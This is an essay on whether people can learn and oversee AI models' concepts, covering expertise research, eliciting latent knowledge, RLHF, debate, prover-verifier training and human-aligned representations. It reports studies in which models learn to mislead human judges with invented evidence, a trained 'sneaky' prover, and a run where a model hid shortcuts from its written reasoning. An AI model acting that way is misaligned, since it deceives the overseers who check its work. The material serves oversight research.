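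Experts and novices also need different amounts of help. Detailed guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who know more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains it by the limits of working memory, which can hold and use only a little information at once. Without guidance, beginners search by trial and error, which uses up that capacity. Experts can rely on what they already know, but if a teacher adds step-by-step instructions, they have to reconcile the instructions with that knowledge, which also takes up working memory.

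Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With more support, learners who knew little did about 0.5 standard deviations better, and learners who knew more did about 0.43 worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the extra support would move an average beginner from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and an average advanced learner down to the 33rd.

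Individual studies don't all agree. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites a study in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more. Kalyuga also sets a lower bar for "expert" than is usual in chess. He uses the word for anyone fluent at a specific kind of task, so a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The research therefore gives good reason to adapt explanations to what learners know, but little guidance on how to teach a world chess champion.

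Tullis and Feder (2023) note that teachers systematically overestimate their students' knowledge across many ages and subjects, perhaps because their own knowledge biases them, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Elizabeth Newton demonstrated this bias in 1990 by asking people to tap out popular songs for listeners to identify. According to The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge*, the tappers expected listeners to recognise half of the songs, but listeners recognised only 2.5% of the 120 songs.

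More expertise can make the problem worse. OpenSesame, a training company, describes an experiment by Pamela Hinds in which people estimated how long beginners would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, and those with more expertise underestimated the time by more. Warnings may not help much. Pohl and Hell reported in 1996 that telling people to avoid the bias did not reduce it.

A model that learns to explain by imitating experts could pick up the same habit, even if its answers are excellent. Training it on beginners' questions and mistakes might help. The safest approach is probably to give the user a few problems before explaining anything, as the tutor Kim and colleagues imagine would.

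### Are some concepts beyond human learning?

One reason a person may fail to learn a concept is lack of time. In some tests, KataGo ran ten million simulations for each move. Someone who examined one position per second without a break would need almost four months to examine that many. They might understand every step and still be unable to use the method in a game.

Memory also limits which concepts people can learn. Kalyuga describes long-term memory as effectively unlimited, but working memory is small. Chess players cope with this by learning chunks, which works only if a concept has parts that recur. A concept that depended on a thousand faint features, each with its own weight, might have no useful chunks. People couldn't hold such a concept in mind, though they could still apply it with a computer.

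People also can't learn to recognise what they can't perceive, such as the tiny changes to pictures that alter a network's answer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect such adversarial examples to remain beyond human reasoning. That may be too pessimistic, since software could magnify the changes until people can see them, though people would still have to learn what the magnified patterns mean.

Missing prior knowledge is often the easiest of these problems to fix, because a teacher can start with the prerequisites. It is harder to fix if a machine-only concept builds on other machine-only concepts, since people would have to learn those first.

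When people do worse than a model, it can be hard to tell why. The people who learned to tell men's retinas from women's still did far worse than the best networks. Perhaps they couldn't see the remaining differences, couldn't combine them, or hadn't trained for long enough.

Philosophers have asked whether a concept could stay out of reach even without these practical limits. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that is wholly untranslatable into our own. He assumed that concepts go with a language, so two sets of concepts differ completely only if nobody can translate one language into the other. But if we couldn't translate any of a creature's sounds, in his view, we would have no reason to think it was speaking, because to recognise speech we have to work out at least some of what the speaker believes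 and means.

Davidson thought we have no grasp of truth independent of translation, so he would not accept the reply that the creature's sentences could be true even though we can't translate them. For example, we understand what it takes for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" to be true by saying, in English, that it is true if and only if snow is white.

Davidson also considered languages that we could only partly translate. He argued that to interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things by our own standards. If a sentence then seems odd, we can conclude that the speaker has either a different concept or a different belief, and nothing forces us to choose one over the other.

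Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists does not depend on what we are able to think about. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine and so could not understand Einstein's general theory of relativity. If one of their philosophers argued that nothing could be true unless they could conceive of it, that philosopher would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to assume that we, in turn, can conceive of everything that is true.

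A defender of Davidson could answer that we know what those people are missing only because we can translate their language into ours, and we know of nobody who can do the same with our language. But that reply is only about evidence, and relativity would still be true if everyone had the mind of a nine-year-old. Nagel's argument therefore seems stronger on whether such truths are possible, while Davidson's explains why it would be hard to identify one.

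Neither argument settles whether people can learn a neural network's concepts. AlphaZero represents material and king safety much as people do, so at least some of its concepts can be translated, but Davidson's main argument doesn't show that people could learn all of them. Networks can also provide a kind of evidence that Davidson's speakers could not. If a feature predicts which new patients will die, we have reason to think it tracks something real before anyone can say what. Davidson might call the feature a useful mechanism rather than a concept, but it could still meet the definition of a concept used here, which doesn't require that any person understand it.

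Repeated failures to teach people a model's concept would not prove that they can't learn it, because a better teacher might succeed. People can also use a concept they will never fully grasp. For example, someone blind from birth can sort laundry with a device that names colours correctly.

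## Can people oversee a model whose concepts they do not share?

A blind person who sorts laundry with a colour-naming device can ask a sighted friend whether the device works. If a model uses a concept that no person has, nobody can check the model in this way. Overseers could ask the model itself, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a model to give the true answer and not just one that people would believe.

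### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. The AI operates these in sequences too complicated for people to follow. Before acting, it uses a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage they would approve.

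Some of those sequences could let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues call this hidden information latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

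People can't supply correct answers about tampering they can't detect, so the natural plan is to train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence and hope that it stays truthful on harder ones. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training: a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage.

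| Case | Diamond in the vault? | What the camera shows | Person's label | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | Yes | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | No | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a bad photograph over the lens | No | An obvious fake | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake image | No | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

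The two reporters agree on the first three cases, so the labels give no reason to prefer the translator. Adding the fourth case to the training data would favor the simulator. The person who labels it sees a diamond and answers "yes", so the simulator would match all four labels and the translator only three.

Better labellers help up to a point. A security engineer would spot fakes that fool a homeowner, so a reporter that simulates the engineer would be right more often. But it would still fail on tricks that engineers can't detect.

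Training on similarity judgments has the same weakness. A model that reproduces experts' odd-one-out choices may group things as experts do, or it may predict their answers but group things differently for everything else.

### When the model's concepts are unfamiliar

Translation is easy if the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The translator only has to find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they lie inside the vault. If the predictor works with atoms, the translator also has to work out which atoms make up a diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which people wouldn't recognise the predictor's internal states as concepts at all. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, calls mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's the core difficulty.

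Unfamiliar concepts also weaken an obvious remedy, which is to penalise complex reporters. A simulator has to contain a model of how people think, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of complexity. If the predictor's concepts are close to people's, a translator might take only 100 units, and the penalty would favour it. If they are very different, the translator might take 5,000, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

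A linear probe is a very simple reporter, so it has the same problem. A researcher who trains a probe for "the diamond is in the vault" on people's labels may instead find a direction that represents "a person would think the diamond is in the vault". If the tampering relies on physics that nobody understands, people can't label any examples of it.

### Proposals for getting truthful answers

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose and write the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera, and the operator uses one of them. An observer who thought of only three other ways would miss it. A reporter that simulated this observer would get the case wrong, which would give the translator an advantage. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a very thorough person who checks all hundred ways. That reporter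 would match the translator throughout training and fail when the camera was hacked in a way that no person could think of.

AI assistants could first help people understand more. Christiano and colleagues see a problem with this even if the assistants are honest, because finding a useful pattern by training a network may take far fewer resources than explaining it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one to also produce explanations of why a particular protein folds as it does. New words and better teaching would run into the same problem.

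People could also try to adopt the model's view of the world outright, by searching for the change to their own view that would most improve their predictions. But the best view for predicting camera footage might not include the concepts of diamonds or thieves, in which case people who adopted it couldn't answer their original question.

Other proposals depend on how the reporter works. A penalty on computation might favour a translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already computed, over a simulator, which has to reason through the scene as a person would. Researchers could also compare a reporter's answers on two nearly identical scenes that both involve tampering. If a person could see the tampering in only one scene, and the reporter mentions it only there, the reporter is probably a simulator. Christiano and colleagues found these ideas more promising, but could still describe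 cases in which the ideas failed.

They deliberately set a severe standard, rejecting a method if they can construct any consistent case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. They fear that a method suited to today's models could fail soon after models overtake people. Someone who expects models to keep mostly human concepts could reasonably accept a method that fails only in strange cases. The evidence on whether models move away from human concepts doesn't settle who is right.

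In 2021 the three researchers hoped for significant progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach. Researchers would try to flag cases in which the predictor predicts a safe-looking diamond for an unusual internal reason, instead of translating its concepts. This could catch new kinds of tampering without anyone naming them. It could also raise false alarms when the unusual reason is harmless, and it would miss any tampering already common in the data used to define "usual".

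After five years, the general problem still seems to be open, partly because success is hard to demonstrate. Testing a reporter on questions people can't answer requires another way to know the answers. Experimenters usually get around this by choosing questions with known answers and using judges who lack the time, skill or information to find them.

### Who judges the answers

Developers already use people's judgments to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained this way.

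In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests. The training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness.

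| Task and source of the training reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase.

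After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. An earlier wrong program for the same problem had passed 58.3% but tended to fail the judges' first test.

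The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing only the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because judges in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. Such training is likely to produce programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones. The general chatbot ratings are better evidence, since nobody designed them around the judges' habits. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often. The cause therefore seems to be the gap between what people approve and what is correct, not reinforcement learning itself.

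Expert judges would presumably catch more errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the judges' skill. Their judges were fairly competent and mainly lacked time. The correct answers for the reading task came from three to five people with no time limit. The ratings behind the first row also came from people with no time limit, so giving raters more time wasn't enough to fix the training. The second model may have learned those ratings imperfectly, leaving errors for the first to exploit.

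The problem of the block that falls on a spring suggests how raters' expertise could matter. Students who wrongly set the weight equal to the spring's force would reward a model for making the same mistake. A physicist who later checked a few answers would notice the mistake, because the training had not rewarded errors that physicists miss. If physicists had rated the answers instead, the remaining errors would more likely be ones that other physicists would miss too.

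Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe on the model's activations. A similar probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.3%) in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. On the programs from ordinary training, the probe did little better than guessing. It may have missed information that was there, or a small model may not represent that its program is wrong.

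### Debate and weak teachers

In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who couldn't easily find the right one alone. The hope is that a judge who can't spot an error unaided will recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

Experiments on debate have had mixed but increasingly encouraging results, according to the review in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In 2022, Alicia Parrish and co-workers found that debates between people didn't make time-limited judges more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and co-workers found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-workers reported that models trained only to persuade could help non-expert judges, both people and other models.

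These studies mostly used questions about fictional stories, and the debaters' advantage was that they had access to the text. A debater could therefore settle a point with a verified quotation that the judge understood. Convincing a judge who lacks a concept the argument depends on is a different problem. If one debater appeals to conservation of energy and the other to balanced forces, a physics novice can't decide between them by checking a quotation.

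Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope that it outperforms its teacher. In 2023 Collin Burns and co-workers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to keep its own answers when confident. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

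This experiment resembles the diamond problem. A student that copies its teacher's mistakes is a simulator, but it is closer to a translator if it uses the labels only to identify the task and then answers from its own knowledge. GPT-4 behaved partly like a translator, which is encouraging. But a large language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may imitate a person's mistakes more easily than a small network's.

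### Training for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check. They call a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any errors. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family, a "prover" that solved the problems and a "verifier" that checked the solutions. In one of the main runs, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size.

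The training repeats three steps.

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Add the new solutions to the collection and train a fresh verifier.

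The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses so that the next verifier can learn to resist them. Without it, the prover could win approval by learning tricks, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose the prover writes the same four solutions in each role. The verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1, an average of 1. The most successful reward rule in the experiment would treat them as follows.

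| Solution | Score relative to average | Correct? | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | Yes | +2 | −2 |
| Second | +1 | No | −1 | +1 |
| Third | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| Fourth | −2 | No | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct but unconvincing, and the helpful prover gets the same penalty for it as for a wrong one. This discourages the prover from using correct methods that the verifier can't follow.

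To test the results on people, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The prover trained only for correct answers became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its work. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds. By the end, they were about as legible as the original model's and correct much more often.

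The helpful prover's solutions were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Rewards like the one for the third solution may partly explain it, though the two roles also shared one network, which probably hurt the helpful one.

The verifier's ability mattered too. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard for people to read. Different training settings might have changed these results. If the pattern is real, a verifier that stands in for people should be weaker than the prover but still able to recognise a good solution.

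It is encouraging that training against a small model helped people, since the model and the people could easily have relied on different things to judge a solution. But the contractors already knew every concept they needed for school mathematics and lacked only time. If a solution depended on a concept that only the prover had, the prover would have to restate the solution in familiar terms or abandon it, and the legibility tax could be much higher.

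Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning a model uses to find an answer from the justification it gives to a checker. A legible solution doesn't have to show how the model reached it, as long as a person can tell whether it is correct. The model could then reason in whatever way works best and write a readable justification afterward.

### When training penalises written reasoning

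Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers have a practical reason to leave that reasoning alone, because they can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. An overseer who counted only the words would have concluded that the model's use of shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

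The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. All of the growth would therefore have been in shortcuts that a reader of the reasoning couldn't see.

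In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the frequency of mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, Google analysed a single small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

The run shows how a model can come to look better to a reader without behaving better. It doesn't show that training a model to use human concepts will make it hide machine-only ones, because the penalty was for shortcuts, not for unfamiliar ideas. But if developers rewarded reasoning for sounding like a physicist's, the easiest thing for the model to change might likewise be its wording.

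Training a model's internal representations to match human judgments is different, because later processing uses those representations. But developers would still need evidence, beyond a closer match to the judgments used in training, that the change had affected how the model works. For example, if they trained a model to group physics problems by principle, they could test whether it now made fewer mistakes on new problems with misleading surface features.

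### A proof too long to read

Mathematics offers a way to check a justification that people can't read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

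*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proof as almost unreadable. A written version would take about 60,000 pages, though Alpöge expected most of them to be unnecessary.

Even so, mathematicians established within a day that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how, using four criteria that a blog on computer-checked mathematics had published eight days before the proof appeared.

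1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **The code proves that statement.** In 17 million lines, a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" could turn out to say something else. The community therefore put the official statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
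4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't have interfered. Two of the programs come with their own proof that they can't accept a false result, as long as set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Andrew Sutherland ran these checks using Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had helped find the proof. That connection is not worrying, because the result came from the checking programs rather than Claude's opinion, and other people got the same result.

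Only the first criterion requires people to share concepts with whoever wrote the proof. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* makes the same point about computer-checked proofs in general, which require a reader to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement. The proof's steps can use any concepts, as long as they are defined in Lean.

That doesn't mean the Riemann proof contains machine-only concepts, because its length alone would make it unreadable even if every step were familiar. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that one too. Someone who read ten lines a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to read the original and a little over three working weeks to read the shorter version. Understanding the shorter version would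 take longer, but it is short enough for people to try.

### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians want understanding as well as correct answers. In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

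The idea that mathematics is rooted in human understanding is older than this dispute. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Universiteit Leiden (2026) presents mathematics in the same way and reports that the Fields medallist Peter Scholze welcomed that June's Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument is not a proof unless people can share it and gain insight from it.

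De Toffoli and Duede's definition does not affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. An engineer or cryptographer who only needs to know whether it is true can rely on the computer checks, but a number theorist who wants to know why it is true, or whether the same method would solve another problem, needs the ideas behind the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who certified the proof, also look forward to work that will explain those ideas.

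The medallists' distinction matters for oversight because a checker can verify each proof a model produces, but people can't use it to predict which problems the model will solve next or to judge whether those problems are worth solving. People who understood the model's method could make some of those predictions. Without that understanding, they can still reject a false proof but may have little idea where the research is heading.

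### Which tasks have such checks

A computer-checked proof is unusually good for oversight because people can state exactly what they want proved, and a simple program can check the proof. Some programming tasks come close. If people can specify precisely what a program must do, a model may be able to prove that the program does it. More often people rely on tests, and Wen and colleagues showed how a wrong program can pass every test a competent judge thinks of.

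Even a precise specification may leave out something important. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list satisfies it, so the specification also has to say that no items may disappear. People understand sorting well enough to notice this omission. But if they don't understand how a model might satisfy a specification in an unwanted way, they may not know what to add.

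People can test a game-playing model by whether it wins, but they can't try every position. KataGo beat people and programs for years before an adversary showed that it misjudged rings of stones. People can also check forecasts against events, though that may take too long to be useful. A hospital that uses an unfamiliar feature to predict five-year survival has to wait five years to check its latest predictions, and the tests for artefacts can only partly make up for the delay.

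Other tasks have no agreed result to compare a model's answer with. When experts scored business proposals for innovativeness, they disagreed with one another, and some changed their own scores a few months later. A model's advice on how many fish people should be allowed to catch depends partly on facts that better data could settle and partly on what people value. No checker could verify the whole recommendation, but people could ask for the forecast of fish numbers separately and test it.

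The diamond example falls between these extremes. Everyone understands what it means for the diamond to be in the vault, and a jeweller could open the door and examine the stone. But the AI chooses among plans before carrying them out, so the jeweller's inspection would often come too late to prevent a theft.

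## What is gained and lost by matching novices, experts or neither?

Developers who can't check every plan an AI makes could instead train it to represent the world more as people do. The usual way is to add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch

The task loss measures how badly the model performs its task, such as classifying photographs. The mismatch measures how far the model's similarities are from those of the target group, and λ (lambda) sets how much the mismatch counts. At λ = 0, the group's judgments have no effect on training. As λ rises, training brings the model closer to the group, even if the model then makes more errors on the task.

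### What a closer match costs

Suppose a physics task is easiest for a model that groups problems as experts do, but the developer has only novices' judgments. For simplicity, let the task loss add up the squared differences between the model's distances and the experts' over the six pairs of problems. Let the mismatch do the same with the novices' distances. The total is then lowest when the model's distance for each pair is

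(experts' distance + λ × novices' distance) / (1 + λ)

Experts put A and B at distance 1 and novices put them at 0, so the model puts them at 1 / (1 + λ).

| λ | Distance from A to B | Correlation with novices | Correlation with experts | Correlation with the crossed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.94 | −0.19 | −0.76 |

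Raising λ from 0 to 1/3 lowers the correlation with experts by only about 0.06 but raises the correlation with novices by 0.31.

At λ = 1, the model reproduces the average of novices and experts and correlates at −1 with the crossed model, which pairs A with D and B with C. A developer who averages the two groups as a compromise therefore ends up further from the crossed grouping than one who matches either group alone. That would be a loss if the crossed grouping were useful.

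This toy task fixes every distance, so any step towards novices loses something. Most real tasks constrain a model less. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that a classifier has to tell tabby cats from raccoons, but its training doesn't require tabby cats to be closer to other cats than to raccoons. A developer may be able to rearrange such categories without making the classifier worse.

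To test this, they fitted a linear transformation of several models' activations to the odd-one-out choices that Hebart and colleagues had collected. One version fitted only people's choices, while another also kept each picture close to its original neighbours. These are the results for one CLIP model, with accuracy averaged over several tests in which the model learned each category from five examples.

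| Version of the model | Agreement with people's choices | Accuracy after five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.71% | 67.71% |
| Fitted to people's choices | 60.13% | 47.62% |
| Fitted, with neighbours preserved | 60.05% | 69.91% |

The simpler fit lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Participants had seen three objects picked at random, so their choices mostly depended on broad categories, and the fitted model lost much of its finer detail. Only 12.2% of pictures kept their closest neighbour, compared with 76.3% when the researchers fitted the model to preserve neighbours. That second version matched people almost as well and learned better than the original model, so most of the loss was avoidable.

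The benefit also seems to depend on the judgments being human. When the researchers fitted the transformation to choices designed to differ from people's, the model either stayed the same or became substantially worse.

Matching brain recordings can also involve a trade-off. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), fine-tuning lowered one vision model's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9% and raised its match with the recordings only from 0.529 to 0.535. Four other models also became less accurate and matched the recordings better.

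### High, middling and low alignment

A model that partly matches human concepts may learn less well than one that barely matches them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgments, then tested how well the models learned new categories from one to 80 examples. The most and least aligned models both learned better from few examples than moderately aligned ones.

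Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shape from a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a new object, and Bob has to work out where it belongs among objects that both of them know. Alice can only answer questions such as "Is it more like the lizard or the plant?" Let ε be the chance that the answer would be the opposite in Bob's representation. Information theory says that each answer then carries at most this many bits:

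1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If Alice and Bob always agree, Bob learns one bit from each of Alice's answers. If they disagree 10% of the time, he learns 0.53 bits from each, so he needs nearly twice as many answers. At 30% he needs more than eight times as many, and at 50% he learns nothing. But if they disagree 90% of the time, he again learns 0.53 bits from each answer, because he can reverse everything Alice says. In few-shot learning, the people who label the examples are like Alice and the model is like Bob.

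The data fit this theory only loosely. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, but the statistical test measured each model's distance from the average model. Particular designs may also explain much of the low-alignment end, since every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. The 491 models are therefore not all independent evidence.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested the models on unusual pictures. The table shows the average accuracy of the five most aligned models, the five closest to average and the five least aligned, ranked by one of three measures of alignment.

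| Test pictures | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps are large partly because some of the models were better classifiers than others. After the researchers accounted for accuracy on ordinary photographs, a model's distance from average alignment correlated with its accuracy on these tests at only 0.11 to 0.24.

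If the U-shape is real, raising λ a little could make a poorly aligned model worse at learning from few examples before further increases make it better. We can't tell from this study whether that happens, because it compared existing models and didn't change any model's alignment.

The relationship also weakened as the test pictures became less like the ones people had judged. It was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothes than for natural photographs, and weaker still for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human representations to be little help in subjects such as protein folding, where they think a model should match the underlying physical laws.

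### How AligNet retrains a model

In their 2025 work on levels of abstraction, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe AligNet, the most thorough attempt to retrain models. People can't label millions of photo triplets for every new model, so the researchers trained a teacher model to imitate people and used its answers instead.

1. Take a large vision model and fit a linear transformation of its activations to people's odd-one-out choices. Fit the uncertainty in those choices as well, so that the teacher is unsure about triplets on which people are likely to differ.
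2. Run the teacher on the photographs in ImageNet and sort them into clusters of similar pictures.
3. Make new triplets by drawing two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Record the probability that the teacher gives to each possible answer.
4. Fine-tune other vision models to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

In AligNet's own formula, λ multiplies the penalty for moving away from the original weights, so raising λ makes the model change less.

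The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of held-out triplets, close to the 66.67% that the researchers estimate is the maximum possible. To test the retrained models, they collected new judgments from 473 people. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, and others required finer distinctions within a category.

| Triplets | Original models | Retrained models | One person compared with the others |
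|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

The scores measure how often a model or person chose the majority's answer. The retrained models could beat individual people on broad categories because they had learned to predict the average participant, whereas each person has quirks. On fine distinctions, the model that started out best did not improve.

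The retrained models' uncertainty about a triplet also correlated more strongly with how long people took to answer it. For broad categories, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Retraining also helped with ordinary tasks. When models learned each category from a single example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On natural photographs that fool most classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) later compared nine AligNet models with their originals and found that the models' average agreement with people's choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The retrained models also predicted brain activity better.

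Google DeepMind (2025) calls the work a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy AI. The results support this for everyday pictures, where a model that groups a lizard with other animals is less likely to surprise its users. But Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgment has many flaws, so matching it perfectly may not always be desirable.

### Learning values from a few examples

Shared representations may also help a model learn what people value. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a household robot that steals candy and gets a mild penalty from its owner. The owner wants the robot to avoid other kinds of theft without having to commit each one first. It can do this only if it sees them as similar to stealing candy.

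Wynn and colleagues analyse a learner that predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In a simple case with two known actions, the prediction is

*s*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *k*)

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the known scores, *s* is the new action's similarity to each known action, and *k* is the similarity between the two known actions. Suppose the known actions are two thefts with scores of −2 and −1, and people would rate both *s* and *k* at 0.5. The prediction for a third theft is then −1, which is a clear warning. If the robot rates *s* at only 0.1, the prediction is −0.2, and it may go ahead. If it rates *k* at 0.1 but gets *s* right, the prediction is about −1.4, a smaller error. So in this example, misjudging how the new action relates to known ones does more harm than misjudging how the known ones relate to each other.

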